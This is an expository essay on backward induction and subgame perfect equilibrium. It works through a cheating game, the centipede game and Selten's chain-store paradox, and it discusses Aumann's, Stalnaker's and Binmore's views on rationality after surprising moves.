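# Backward induction and subgame perfect equilibrium for agents with non-standard updating rules

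## Sequential games, strategies and Nash equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In many games the players move in order, so one player can see another's move before replying. Backward induction solves such games by working from the last move back to the first. The solution it finds is called a subgame perfect equilibrium, which is roughly a set of plans that no player would want to drop at any point in the game, whatever has happened so far. Both notions assume that a player takes the past as settled and does what is best from there. Some decision theorists have proposed agents that instead keep choosing by the beliefs they held before they observed anything. It is much less clear that backward induction and subgame perfect equilibrium identify the right way for such agents to play.

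One small game shows the difficulty. Player A can cheat player B or refrain. If A refrains, each gets 2. If A cheats, B can either accept this, which leaves A with 3 and B with 1, or punish A, which leaves both with 0.

### The game tree

Drawn out, with A's payoff written first, the cheating game looks like this:

```
A ─┬─ refrain ───────────────────────── (2, 2)
   │
   └─ cheat ───── B ─┬─ do not punish ─ (3, 1)
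                     │
                     └─ punish ──────── (0, 0)
```

Game theorists call such a drawing a game tree. Each point where the lines fork is a decision for one player, each line is a move, and each end point gives the payoffs. A textbook chapter by Osborne (2004), *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, defines the same object by four components: the players, the complete sequences of moves that can occur, a rule that assigns a player to move after each incomplete sequence, and each player's preferences over the complete sequences. The cheating game has three complete sequences (refrain; cheat, then punish; cheat, then do not punish). A moves at the start, and B moves after "cheat".

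Osborne's example is a firm deciding whether to enter a market that another firm already holds. If the challenger stays out, the payoffs are (1, 2). If it enters, the incumbent either acquiesces, for payoffs of (2, 1), or fights, for (0, 0). The payoffs differ slightly from those of the cheating game, but each player ranks the three outcomes in the same order in both games, so most of what Osborne proves about entry also holds for cheating.

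The payoffs measure how much each player wants each outcome, all things considered. They would already reflect any desire B had to punish out of anger or to deter future cheats. In this game, B does worse by punishing A for cheating. When nothing is left to chance, only the order of a player's payoffs matters. When chance is involved, their sizes matter too, because the theory then assumes that a player maximises the expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

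B sees what A has done before replying. In many other games, players have less information. In Kuhn poker, a toy version of poker with two players and three cards, neither player knows the other's card, so a player has to bet the same way at points of the tree that differ only in that card. A set of points that the player who moves there cannot tell apart is called an information set. Sakos (2025), in *Foundations of Extensive Form Games*, illustrates the difference this makes with two versions of a small tree. Player 1 picks one of two moves and player 2 answers with one of two replies. If player 2 sees the first move, player 2 has two information sets and can plan a separate reply for each, which makes four possible plans. If the first move is hidden, the two points merge into one information set and only two plans remain. A game has perfect information when every information set contains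 a single point, as in the cheating game.

A weaker condition is perfect recall: a player never forgets what they knew or did earlier. A poker player who remembers every bet so far can satisfy it without knowing the opponent's hand. A driver who reaches a junction and cannot remember whether the last turn was left or right does not satisfy it. In Sakos's formal version, any two routes to the same information set must contain the same sequence of the player's own actions. No two information sets share an action label in Sakos's setup, so this sequence also records which information sets the player has passed through. A and B each move at most once and so have nothing to forget, which means perfect recall becomes a real restriction only in larger games.

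### Strategies

A strategy is a plan that specifies what a player does at every point where they might have to move. A has two strategies, "refrain" and "cheat". B also has two, "punish" and "do not punish", which specify what B does if A cheats. B has a strategy even when A refrains and B never has to move.

A cannot decide without this information. Refraining brings A 2, while cheating brings 3 or 0, depending on a move that nobody will make if A refrains.

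A strategy must also cover the decision points that the player's own earlier moves rule out. Leyton-Brown and Wright note in *Game Theoretic Analysis* that a pure strategy, meaning one without randomising, assigns an action to every one of a player's decision points, "even those that will never be reached". In Osborne's example, player 1 can stop at once, for payoffs of (2, 0), or continue. If player 1 continues, player 2 can end the game at (3, 1) or hand the move back, and then player 1 chooses between (1, 2) and (0, 0). One of player 1's four strategies is "stop at once, and choose (1, 2) at the last move", although a player who stops at once never gets a last move. Osborne admits that it is odd to call this a strategy.

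The odd entry is still needed, because whether player 1 should stop depends on what player 2 expects player 1 to choose at the end, even though stopping means that choice is never reached. If player 2 expects (1, 2), player 2 will hand the move back, so player 1 would get only 1 by continuing and does better to stop. If player 2 expects (0, 0), player 2 will take (3, 1) instead, so player 1 should continue. One can also read the entry as player 1's plan for what to do after continuing by mistake.

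Players may also randomise. For example, B might punish with probability p. In larger games, a player can either draw one complete strategy at random before play begins or randomise separately at each information set. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that a player with perfect recall can produce the same probabilities over end points with either method. B has only one information set, so the two methods are identical here.

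Once every player has a strategy, the end point of the game is determined, so the tree can be converted into a table. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (Apt and Simon, 2022) defines this table as a list of each player's strategies, with the payoffs at the resulting end point entered for each combination of strategies.

| | B: punish | B: do not punish |
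|---|---|---|
| **A: refrain** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **A: cheat** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

The top row contains the same pair twice because B never moves when A refrains. The table also leaves out the order of play, so a reader who had only the table would think that A and B each pick a plan once, without seeing the other's choice, and then stick to it.

### The equilibria of the cheating game

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In symbols, if s* is the set of strategies and u_i(s) is player i's payoff when everyone plays according to s, then s* is a Nash equilibrium when

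u_i(s*) ≥ u_i(r_i, s*_−i) for every player i and every strategy r_i open to that player,

where s*_−i stands for the strategies of everyone except i. John Nash defined the notion in 1950, and Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, still describe it as the default solution concept of game theory, though they go on to criticise it as an incomplete account of how players behave in the long run.

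Only four combinations of pure strategies need checking.

- "Cheat, do not punish" is an equilibrium. A would drop from 3 to 2 by refraining, and B would drop from 1 to 0 by punishing.
- "Refrain, punish" is an equilibrium as well. A would drop from 2 to 0 by cheating. B gets 2 with either strategy and so gains nothing by changing.
- "Refrain, do not punish" fails, because A can move from 2 to 3 by cheating.
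- "Cheat, punish" fails on both sides: A would rather refrain, and B would rather let it pass.

Now suppose B punishes cheating with probability p. A's expected payoff from cheating is 0 × p + 3 × (1 − p) = 3(1 − p), while refraining gives A 2. A does at least as well by refraining when 3(1 − p) ≤ 2, that is, when p is at least 1/3. B gets 2 whatever p is, as long as A refrains. Every pair "refrain, punish with probability p" with p between 1/3 and 1 is therefore a Nash equilibrium, so the threat can deter A without being certain. The threshold depends on the sizes of the payoffs and not just on their order. In Osborne's entry game the threshold is 1/2, because the challenger stands to gain 1 by entering unopposed and to lose 1 in a fight, whereas A stands to gain 1 by cheating unpunished and to lose 2 if B punishes.

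A might also randomise, but this adds no equilibria. Suppose A cheats with some probability q above zero. B then faces the choice between 0 and 1 with positive probability, so B's only best strategy is never to punish. But if B never punishes, A strictly prefers to cheat, so q must be 1, which gives the equilibrium "cheat, do not punish" again.

So the game has infinitely many Nash equilibria but only two equilibrium outcomes: (3, 1), where A cheats and goes unpunished, and (2, 2), where A refrains for fear of a punishment that is never carried out. A prefers the first and B the second. The definition of Nash equilibrium gives no basis for choosing between them.

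However, the (2, 2) equilibria are hard to justify with the usual defence of Nash equilibrium, which is that people who play a game many times against changing opponents learn from experience what the others do. Osborne points out that this defence fails for a challenger that always stays out, since it never sees what an incumbent does after entry. Similarly, an A who always refrains never finds out whether B would punish, so if A believes that B would, that belief must come from something other than experience of playing the game.

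### B before and after the cheating

It might come from thinking about B's reasons, which look different at different moments. Seeing why requires the idea of updating. A player starts with prior beliefs, which give each possibility a probability, and then observes something. In standard Bayesian updating, the player removes every possibility that the observation excludes and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion until they add up to 1 again.

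*Strategic and extensive games* (Osborne, 2005) gives an example in which a random device selects x, y or z, each with probability 1/3, and player 1 learns only that it was not z. The probabilities of x and y then rise from 1/3 to 1/2 each. Player 1 must now act either softly or hard, and knows that player 2 acts softly after x and hard after y. (The labels are added here.) Acting softly gives player 1 a payoff of 6 against a soft opponent and 2 against a hard one, an average of 4. Acting hard gives 7 against a soft opponent and 0 against a hard one, an average of 3.5, so player 1 does better by acting softly.

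This is a conditional evaluation, in which player 1 judges the rest of the strategy by beliefs revised after an observation. In a prior evaluation, player 1 judges the whole strategy by the beliefs held before observing anything. Suppose that after z player 2 acts softly and player 1 acts hard, for a payoff of 7. The full strategy "soft unless it was z" is then worth (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5 at the start, and "hard in every case" is worth (7 + 0 + 7)/3, or about 4.67. Soft is again better, so both evaluations lead to the same choice here.

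B's best choice can depend on whether B evaluates strategies before or after updating on A's move. Suppose that, before A moves, B expects A to find out B's strategy and respond in A's own interest. "Punish" is then worth 2 to B, because A will refrain from cheating, and "do not punish" is worth 1, because A will cheat. By prior evaluation, B should adopt "punish". Now suppose that A cheats anyway. B updates and rules out the branch on which A refrains, so punishing is now worth 0 and not punishing is worth 1. By conditional evaluation, B should not punish. B's preferences are the same in both evaluations, and the recommendation changes only because B no longer counts the case in which A refrains.

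The prior evaluation favoured punishing only because B supposed that A's move depends on B's strategy. If B instead treats the chance that A cheats as a fixed number q, "punish" is worth 2(1 − q) and "do not punish" is worth 2(1 − q) + q, which is more unless q is zero. "Refrain, punish" qualifies as a Nash equilibrium because B expects never to have to carry out the punishment, so planning it does not lower B's expected payoff.

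Osborne proves that if a strategy is best at the start, given what the others do, it is still best at every point that play reaches when everyone follows their strategies. If there were a better way to continue from such a point, the player could have included it in the strategy from the beginning and done better overall. So in equilibrium, a player can want to abandon their strategy only at points that play does not reach. In "refrain, punish", B's only decision is at such a point.

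B could deter A by making a binding commitment to punish before A moves, but the game tree contains no such move. B can announce an intention to punish, but Osborne considers such threats not credible, because a player who had to carry one out would prefer not to. A must decide whether the threat is a reason to refrain before finding out whether B will carry it out.

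## Subgame perfect equilibrium and how backward induction finds it

In 1965 the German economist Reinhard Selten proposed testing such threats by checking whether B would still want to carry them out once A had cheated. Here B would not, because B does better by letting the cheating pass. A threat that fails this test is called non-credible, and Selten designed a stricter notion of equilibrium to exclude sets of strategies that rely on one.

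### Subgames

A subgame is a part of a game that starts at a decision point known to the player who moves there, contains everything after it and doesn't split any information set. With perfect information, every decision point starts a subgame, including the first, whose subgame is the whole game. The cheating game therefore has two subgames, the whole game and the part after "cheat", in which only B has a choice.

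A subgame perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. To write this in symbols for games with perfect information, let u_i(s | h) be player i's payoff if play has somehow arrived at point h and everyone follows the strategies s from there on. Then s* is a subgame perfect equilibrium when

u_i(s* | h) ≥ u_i((r_i, s*_−i) | h) for every player i, every point h at which i moves, and every strategy r_i open to i.

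"Refrain, punish" fails the condition at the point after "cheat". The left side is B's payoff from punishing, which is 0, and the right side is 1 if r_i is "do not punish". A plan to punish with probability p also fails unless p is zero, because B then expects 1 − p, which is less than 1. So no equilibrium in which fear of punishment deters A is subgame perfect. "Cheat, do not punish" satisfies the condition, because B prefers 1 to 0 after A cheats and A, given B's strategy, prefers 3 to 2.

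Every subgame perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, since the whole game is one of the subgames. But not every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect, as the cheating game shows. Subgame perfection is therefore a refinement of Nash equilibrium, meaning that it keeps only some of the Nash equilibria.

Selten first called these equilibria "perfect". He later found that they did not resolve all the difficulties about unreached parts of a game, so in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) he used "perfect" for a stricter concept and renamed the earlier one "subgame perfect".

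One can also defend subgame perfection without assuming that A reasons about B's motives. Osborne suggests imagining that players occasionally make mistakes or experiment. In the long run, even an A who normally doesn't cheat then sees how B responds to cheating. When A does cheat, B does better by letting it pass than by punishing it, so a habit of punishing would not last.

### The backward-induction algorithm

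For a finite game with perfect information in which no player ever faces a tie, the procedure is short.

1. Find the subgames in which only one move remains, and select the best move for the player who makes it.
2. Replace each of these subgames by the payoffs that the selected move leads to.
3. The moves just before them are now the last ones. Repeat both steps until no move is left.

The solution consists of all the selected moves, including those at points that play will not reach.

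In the cheating game, B's decision is the only subgame with one move left. B gets 0 from punishing and 1 from not punishing, so B does not punish, and (3, 1) replaces B's decision point. A then chooses between (2, 2) and (3, 1) and cheats, so (3, 1) is the only remaining outcome.

Osborne's three-move game needs one more round of backward induction. Player 1 can stop at once for (2, 0) or continue. At the last move, player 1 would choose (1, 2) over (0, 0). Player 2 would therefore pass the move back to player 1 rather than end the game at (3, 1). Player 1 would get only 1 by continuing, so player 1 stops at once.

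This game has another Nash equilibrium, in which player 1 continues and plans to choose (0, 0) at the end, and player 2 ends the game at (3, 1) to avoid that. Player 1 gets 3, more than the 2 that backward induction gives. But the threat is not credible, because carrying it out would require player 1 to accept a payoff of 0 when they could get 1. B's threat in the cheating game is not credible for the same reason.

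Backward induction does select deterrence when a player can commit. In one of Osborne's exercises, an army occupying an island does better by burning the bridge to the mainland, which removes its own option to retreat. The cheating game changes in the same way if B has an opening move that deletes "do not punish" and does not itself reduce B's payoff. After the deletion, A gets 2 by refraining and 0 by cheating, so A refrains. B then gets 2 instead of 1, so by backward induction B makes the deletion.

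We can also reach this result from the table of the cheating game. "Punish" never gives B more than "do not punish", and gives B less if A cheats, so "do not punish" weakly dominates "punish". Once we delete "punish", A gets 3 by cheating and 2 by refraining, so we can delete "refrain" too. Van Damme (2002) reports in *Strategic Equilibrium* that in perfect-information games without ties, repeatedly deleting weakly dominated strategies always leads to the backward-induction outcome, though it need not select the same strategies at points that play does not reach.

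### Existence, uniqueness and ties

Every finite game with perfect information has at least one subgame perfect equilibrium. Each player chooses among finitely many moves at each step, so at least one move is best and backward induction can always continue. Osborne shows why finiteness matters with a game in which a single player names any number below 1 and receives that number as a payoff. Whatever number the player names, there is a larger one below 1, so no choice is best and the game has no equilibrium.

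Finite games with hidden or simultaneous moves also have a subgame perfect equilibrium, provided that players may randomise.

A finite perfect-information game has a unique subgame perfect equilibrium if it has "no relevant ties" (Battigalli 2026, *Backward Induction and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium*). This means that wherever two complete courses of play diverge, the player who moves at that point is not indifferent between them. The cheating game meets this condition. A chooses between refraining and cheating, and A's possible payoffs of 2, 3 and 0 all differ. B chooses between payoffs of 1 and 0. The condition would still hold if B got the same payoff from A's refraining as from letting A cheat, because B never chooses between those two outcomes.

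Now suppose that punishing did not lower B's payoff, so that the payoffs after punishment were (0, 1). If A cheated, B would be indifferent between punishing and not punishing, so both replies would be best. Osborne's extended algorithm works back to the start separately for each reply. A cheats if B would not punish and refrains if B would. Both strategy pairs are subgame perfect, so the threat that the original payoffs ruled out is now part of a subgame perfect equilibrium. But A cannot work out from B's preferences which reply to expect.

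In some games with a continuum of moves, subgame perfect equilibrium requires an indifferent player to break a tie in a particular way. Van Damme describes a game in which player 1 picks a number x between 0 and 1, and player 2 sees x and picks a number y from the same range. Player 1 gets xy and player 2 gets (1 − x)y. Whenever x is below 1, player 2's best choice is y = 1, so player 1 gets x and wants it to be as large as possible. At x = 1, player 2 gets 0 whatever y is. But if player 2 picked a y below 1 there, player 1 would have no best choice, because player 1 could improve on any x below 1 by picking a slightly larger one. The only subgame perfect equilibrium therefore has player 2 pick y = 1 even when indifferent.

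### The one-shot deviation principle

Checking subgame perfection directly from the definition requires comparing a player's strategy with every alternative at every point. A player who chooses between two moves at each of ten points has 1,024 strategies. Under the one-shot deviation principle, a set of strategies in a finite game with perfect information is subgame perfect if and only if no player, at any point, can gain by changing the move at that point alone and following the old strategy afterwards. The player with ten points then has only ten changes to check.

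Ray's *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle* traces the principle to David Blackwell's 1965 work on single-person decisions over time. The principle carries over to games because each player faces a one-person problem when the other players' strategies are fixed.

One direction is immediate, since a strategy that no alternative beats cannot lose to a single change. For the other direction, suppose that a strategy s passes every single-move check, but that a different strategy s′ does better from some point x. The proof removes the differences between them one at a time:

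1. In a finite game, s and s′ differ at finitely many points along the course of play from x. Let y be the last of these points.
2. From y onwards, s′ differs from s by one move. Since s passes the check at y, returning to its move there is at least as good, judged from y.
3. Make that change in s′. **The proof now assumes that what is at least as good judged from y is also at least as good judged from x.** The altered s′ therefore still beats s from x.
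4. Repeat this until only one difference is left. The remaining strategy beats s and differs from it by a single move, which contradicts the supposition that s passed every check.

Step 3 requires the player's later self to rank outcomes as the earlier self does. Ray calls this assumption consistency. It holds automatically in finite trees with payoffs at the end points, because a player assigns the same number to each end point throughout the game.

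If a player's ranking of outcomes changes during the game, a strategy can pass every single-move check and still be bad. Suppose a player can stop for a payoff of 2 or continue and then go left or right. At the start, they value going left at 3 and going right at 0, but they know they would prefer right once they got there. The strategy of stopping, and going right if the second move is reached, passes both checks. Changing only the first move would lower the payoff to 0 by the earlier ranking, and changing only the second would be worse by the later ranking. But changing both would raise the payoff to 3 by the earlier ranking.

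B's conflict in the cheating game has a different source, because B values each end point the same before and after A cheats. The conflict came from the assumption that A responds to B's strategy. The one-shot deviation principle, like Nash equilibrium, drops this assumption by holding A's strategy fixed.

Infinite games need a further assumption, which Ray calls continuity. The combined effect on the payoff of all moves after a given period must approach zero as that period gets later. Without this assumption, the principle can fail. Suppose a player chooses a or b in every period and earns 1 for choosing a infinitely often and 0 otherwise. A player who plans always to choose b gains nothing by changing any one move, but would gain 1 by always choosing a.

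### How far backward induction and subgame perfection coincide

Osborne states that backward induction, extended to cover ties, yields exactly the subgame perfect equilibria of perfect-information games of bounded length. Catonini and Penta point out that the algorithm in its strict form applies only to games with perfect and complete information and no relevant ties, but economists have long used backward reasoning on other games too. In *Generalized Backward Induction*, Kaminski (2019) calls this wider practice a "folk algorithm" and sets out to prove when it works.

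A proof is necessary because subgame perfection and backward induction involve different games. To test whether strategies in the cheating game are subgame perfect, we check B's choice and the whole game. Backward induction also starts with B's choice, but then replaces it with its result, which leaves a smaller game in which A chooses between (2, 2) and (3, 1). This smaller game is not a subgame of the original.

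Kaminski's version of the algorithm works through the starting points of subgames. It removes a subgame, or several that do not overlap, replaces each with equilibrium payoffs, and continues towards the start of the game. If a subgame has several equilibria, the algorithm follows each one separately. Games may include hidden moves, infinitely many moves at a point, or infinitely long play. Kaminski proves that the surviving strategies are exactly the subgame perfect equilibria, and that the order in which subgames are removed does not affect the result. The theorem covers all strategies without randomising. It also covers randomised strategies if players randomise over finitely many moves at a time and only finitely often along any course of play, which is always true in a finite game.

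The proof also corrects a common textbook version of the method, which replaces each subgame with the payoffs of one of its Nash equilibria. Kaminski requires a subgame perfect equilibrium instead. Suppose the cheating game follows some earlier move. Since (2, 2) is the outcome of a Nash equilibrium, the textbook method would allow us to replace the whole cheating game with (2, 2), and the solution would again rely on the threat to punish.

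Removing many subgames at once makes some large games manageable. In Kaminski's example, two players take turns naming numbers. The first names a number from 1 to 10, each later number must exceed the previous one by 1 to 10, and whoever first names 100 or more wins. The players can reach the number 10 in 512 ways, so drawing the whole tree is impractical. But anyone who moves after a number from 90 to 99 can win by naming 100. Whoever names 89 therefore wins, because the opponent must then name a number in that range. The same reasoning applies to 78, 67 and so on down to 1, so the first player wins by starting with 1.

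Backward induction does not simplify an infinitely repeated game, because the game that remains after each round is as hard to solve as the original. It also doesn't help when the only subgame is the whole game, which can easily happen when some moves are hidden.

### Hidden moves, trembles and beliefs

Suppose that A has two methods of cheating, X and Y, and that B can see that A cheated but not how. Both methods have the same payoffs as cheating did before. B now has one information set with two points. Neither point can start a subgame, because the subgame would contain one of the points and leave out the other. The only subgame is the whole game, so any Nash equilibrium counts as subgame perfect. "Refrain, punish" is therefore no longer ruled out, even though punishing is worse for B whichever method A used.

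Selten's stricter notion of 1975, now known as trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, deals with this by making sure that play can reach every information set. At each of their information sets, players may tremble, which means that they may make a move they did not intend. A player who intends to make move c with probability s(c) in fact makes it with probability

(1 − ε)s(c) + εσ(c),

where ε is the small chance of a tremble and σ(c), which is always above zero, is the chance that a tremble results in c. One finds the equilibria of the game with trembles and lets ε shrink towards zero. A set of strategies is trembling-hand perfect if such equilibria approach it for at least one choice of trembles.

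In the game with two methods, A now cheats by accident with some small probability q even when intending to refrain. Punishing lowers B's payoff by 1 when A cheats, so B's expected payoff is lower by q with "punish" than with "do not punish". B was indifferent between the two plans when A was certain to refrain, but now prefers not to punish. A therefore cheats, and only the outcome (3, 1) remains as the probability of trembles goes to zero.

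Selten proved that every finite game with perfect recall has a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium and that every such equilibrium is subgame perfect. He modelled a player who moves several times as separate agents, one at each of the player's information sets, all with the player's own payoffs. Van Damme describes these agents as "a team of identically motivated agents". Like step 3 of the proof above, this model assumes that later selves want what earlier selves want.

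Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, instead required a solution to specify what each player would believe at every information set, including those that play does not reach. Every decision must be part of an optimal strategy for the rest of the game given those beliefs. Standard Bayesian updating cannot supply the beliefs at an unreached information set, because it would have to divide by the probability of reaching that set, which is zero.

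Kreps and Wilson filled this gap with a consistency condition on beliefs, which is separate from Ray's consistency condition. The beliefs must be the limit of beliefs computed by Bayesian updating from strategies that give every move positive probability, as those strategies approach the proposed ones. Strategies and beliefs that meet both requirements form a sequential equilibrium. In the game with two methods, B gets 1 by not punishing and 0 by punishing, whatever B believes about the method, so the threat fails here too.

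B's beliefs start to matter if the two methods have different effects. Suppose an unpunished cheat by method Y gives A only 1 and B −1, while punishment still leaves both with 0. If B thinks that A used X with probability m, not punishing is worth m − (1 − m) = 2m − 1 to B. Punishing is worth 0, so B is willing to punish when m is at most 1/2. "Refrain, punish" is now a sequential equilibrium, supported by B's belief that an A who cheated probably used Y. The belief m = 1/3, for example, meets the consistency condition because it results from trembles that lead to Y twice as often as to X. The same trembles make the pair trembling-hand perfect.

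B's belief is odd, however. Method X brings A 3 if B does not punish, while Y brings only 1, and punishment leaves A with 0 either way. If A hoped to get away with cheating, A would have used X. Proper equilibrium, which Roger Myerson introduced in 1978, rules out B's belief by requiring worse mistakes to be far less likely than less harmful ones. Y is the worse choice for A whenever there is some chance that B will not punish, so B must attribute the cheating almost entirely to X and therefore will not punish.

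Every trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is sequential, given suitable beliefs, and every sequential equilibrium is subgame perfect. Van Damme reports that the trembling-hand perfect and sequential equilibrium strategies are the same for almost all payoffs. In *The One-Deviation Principle for Sequential Rationality*, Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth extend the method of checking one move at a time to sequential equilibrium, under a weak consistency condition on beliefs.

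## What backward induction assumes about the players

Backward induction needs few assumptions about the players in the cheating game. B moves last, so B only has to prefer 1 to 0 and act on that preference. A has to believe this about B at the start, before anything surprising has happened. In longer games, a player may have to predict the later moves of someone who has just made a move that rational players supposedly never make. Since the 1980s, game theorists and philosophers have disagreed about whether backward induction still works in those cases.

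### The premises in a short centipede game

The usual example is the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981. Two players take turns, and whoever has the move either stops the game or lets it continue. Continuing increases the total payoff, but a player who continues loses a little if the other player then stops. The three-move version below uses the payoffs from Aumann's *On the Centipede Game* (1998). The players are Ann and Bob, and Ann's payoff is listed first.

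```
Ann ── continue ── Bob ── continue ── Ann ── continue ── (3, 6)
 │                  │                  │
stop               stop               stop
 │                  │                  │
(2, 1)             (1, 4)             (4, 3)
```

At the last decision point, Ann prefers 4 to 3 and stops. Bob therefore expects 3 from continuing and 4 from stopping, so he stops. Ann then expects 1 from continuing and 2 from stopping, so she stops at once and the game ends at (2, 1). Both players would have done better at either of the two rightmost outcomes.

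The argument assumes more about the players with each step towards the start:

1. Ann would be rational at the last point.
2. Bob would be rational at his point, and he would still believe premise 1 after seeing Ann continue.
3. Ann is rational at the start, and she believes premise 2.

The second premise is the problem, because Bob has to rely on his belief about Ann only if she doesn't stop immediately, which the three premises together rule out.

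A fairly small doubt is enough to change the result. Suppose that Bob, having seen Ann continue, thinks she will continue again with probability p. Continuing is then worth 6p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 3p to him. Stopping gives him 4, so he should continue if p is above 1/3. Now suppose that Ann, at the start, thinks Bob will continue with probability q. If she continues and plans to stop at her next move, she expects 4q + (1 − q) = 1 + 3q. Stopping immediately gives her 2, so a perfectly rational Ann should continue if q is above 1/3. She might think Bob is that likely to continue because she expects her move to make him doubt that she is rational.

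### Aumann's theorem

Robert Aumann made the premises precise in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995). A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Aumann proved that if the players' rationality is common knowledge at the start of a game with perfect information, they reach the backward-induction outcome.

Apt and Simon describe his model as a set of possible states of the world, each of which specifies a complete strategy for every player. Players may be unable to tell some states apart, and they know a fact if it is true in all the states they consider possible. Every player knows their own strategy. A player is rational if they have no decision point, reached or unreached, at which they know that another strategy would give them a higher payoff from there on. The theorem applies to finite games without relevant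 ties.

In the centipede game, the proof follows the same steps as the algorithm. In any state where rationality is common knowledge, Ann knows that stopping at the last point pays her 4 and continuing pays 3, so her strategy must be to stop there. Bob knows that Ann is rational, so he knows this part of her strategy, and his own strategy must be to stop at his point. Ann knows that Bob would stop there, so she stops at the start. Common knowledge of rationality is also possible, because it holds in a model with a single state in which everyone uses their backward-induction strategy.

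What backward induction assumes about the players depends on how rationality is defined. Aumann calls players substantively rational if they would choose rationally at every decision point, even those they know the game will not reach. He calls them materially rational if they choose rationally at the points the game does reach.

Suppose that in the cheating game A refrains, B's strategy is to punish, and both facts are common knowledge. A is rational, because A knows that cheating would bring 0. B is materially rational, because B never has to move. Common knowledge of material rationality is therefore compatible with a threat that deters A. But B isn't substantively rational, because if A cheated, punishing would give B a lower payoff than not punishing. Aumann's theorem excludes the threat only because his definition of rationality also covers what B would do at a point that play never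 reaches.

In the centipede game, the weaker condition, common knowledge of material rationality, is enough to produce the backward induction outcome. Aumann proves this in his 1998 note, where a player at a decision point knows that play has reached it. If the latest point that play could reach under this condition were the third, Ann would stop there, and Bob, knowing this, would have continued for 3 when he could have stopped for 4. If it were the second, Bob would stop there, and Ann would have continued for 1 when she could have stopped for 2. Both cases contradict rationality, so play cannot get past the first point.

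This proof uses rationality only at points that play reaches, so it does not depend on what a player would do after a move that does not happen. Aumann concludes that this avoids the dispute about surprising moves, at least for the centipede game. But the cheating game shows that the same method cannot establish backward induction in general.

### What to believe after a surprising move

The economists Ken Binmore and Philip Reny and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, among others, have objected to the assumption that players will keep believing in rationality whatever happens. Wlodek Rabinowicz describes two versions of this objection in *Grappling With the Centipede*. A player who has made many irrational moves may be less likely to move rationally in future. More importantly, the other players may lose confidence that this player will move rationally.

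Suppose Bob was certain that Ann would stop at the start, and she continues. He has to give up some belief. He could decide that her hand slipped, or that she is rational but wrongly expected him to continue. In both cases he should still expect her to stop at the last point, so he stops, and backward induction gives the right answer for him. Or he could decide that Ann isn't the kind of player he took her for and may well continue again. If he puts the chance that she will continue again above 1/3, he should continue. The premises about rationality don't determine which of these conclusions he should draw. Lecture slides by Pacuit and Roy discuss a similar three-move game and point out that rationality is no longer common knowledge once Bob has to move, whether Ann made a mistake or doubted Bob's rationality.

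Binmore argues in *Rationality and Backward Induction* that a rational player follows the backward-induction path because of what would happen if they left it. But leaving it would be irrational, and the other players would be foolish to ignore that when choosing their replies. A model that includes only rational behaviour therefore leaves out the irrational behaviour that a rational player has to consider. Binmore accepts the logic of Aumann's proof, but he thinks results like it are much less significant than they look because they are about the wrong model.

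Binmore's preferred solution to the three-move centipede game is a different Nash equilibrium, in which Ann stops at once but Bob would continue with probability 1/3. With the payoffs above, Ann expects 2 from continuing, the same as from stopping, so continuing would be just as rational. Binmore denies that common knowledge of rationality at the start rules this equilibrium out. He later argued, in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012), that one can justify Aumann's claim by suitably reinterpreting "knowledge".

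*Counterfactuals in wonderland* (Samet, 2005) explains why Aumann's players do not have Bob's problem. In Aumann's model, the players know that even if someone deviated, there would still be common knowledge of rationality for the rest of the game. Samet compares them to Humpty Dumpty, who is certain that he will never fall off his wall and equally certain that the King's men would pick him up if he did. A deviation would show that the players were wrong about something, but it would not change their confidence in each other's future rationality.

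Stalnaker proved that common knowledge of substantive rationality does not imply backward induction, which appears to contradict Aumann's theorem. According to Halpern's *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, both theorems are correct. Aumann and Stalnaker agree that a substantively rational player would choose rationally at any point if play reached it, but they interpret this "if" differently. Aumann judges the player's choice at that point by what the player actually knows at the start. Stalnaker judges it by what the player believes in the nearest possible state where play does reach that point. Those beliefs may have changed, since the player has seen something unexpected.

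The difference can affect the outcome. Suppose that Ann and Bob play another three-move game in which stopping at the three points gives (2, 2), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and continuing to the end gives (3, 3). Backward induction has both players continue throughout. On Stalnaker's reading, however, the following situation is also consistent with common knowledge of substantive rationality:

- Ann stops at the start, because she knows that Bob would stop next and leave her with 1.
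- Bob would stop, because a surprising move by Ann would convince him that she was likely to stop at the last point and leave him with 0.
- Ann would in fact continue at the last point, for 3.

Each player is rational at every point, given what they would believe there, yet both get 2 instead of 3. On Aumann's reading, Bob's plan to stop is irrational because he knows at the start of the game that Ann would continue at the end.

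Halpern recovers Aumann's result from Stalnaker's framework by adding a condition on how beliefs change. When a player learns that play has reached a certain point, they must keep ruling out any plans for the rest of the game that they had already ruled out. This condition generalizes premise 2 of the centipede argument. Whether it's reasonable seems to depend on what the player knows about the other player. A single odd move by Ann is probably a slip if she has a long record of careful play, but Bob has much less reason to treat it as one if he has never met her.

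B's threat in the cheating game still fails on Stalnaker's reading as well as on Aumann's. A has no further move after cheating, so B's best reply doesn't depend on any belief about A.

### The chain-store paradox

Surprising moves start to matter for deterrence when B plays against many people in turn. In 1978 Selten described a chain store with branches in twenty towns. One town at a time, a local competitor decides whether to enter the market. If it enters, the store either shares the market or starts a price war. The store gets 5 in a town if the competitor stays out, 2 if the store shares the market and 0 if it fights. These payoffs have the same order as B's in the cheating game, so we can also picture twenty As deciding in turn whether to cheat the same B, each having seen every earlier move.

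By backward induction, the twentieth A cheats and B does not punish, because there is nobody left to deter. Punishing the nineteenth A could help B only by deterring the twentieth, who will cheat anyway, so B does not punish the nineteenth either. The nineteenth A can work this out and cheats too. The same reasoning applies back to the first A, so all twenty cheat and B gets 1 from each, or 20 in total.

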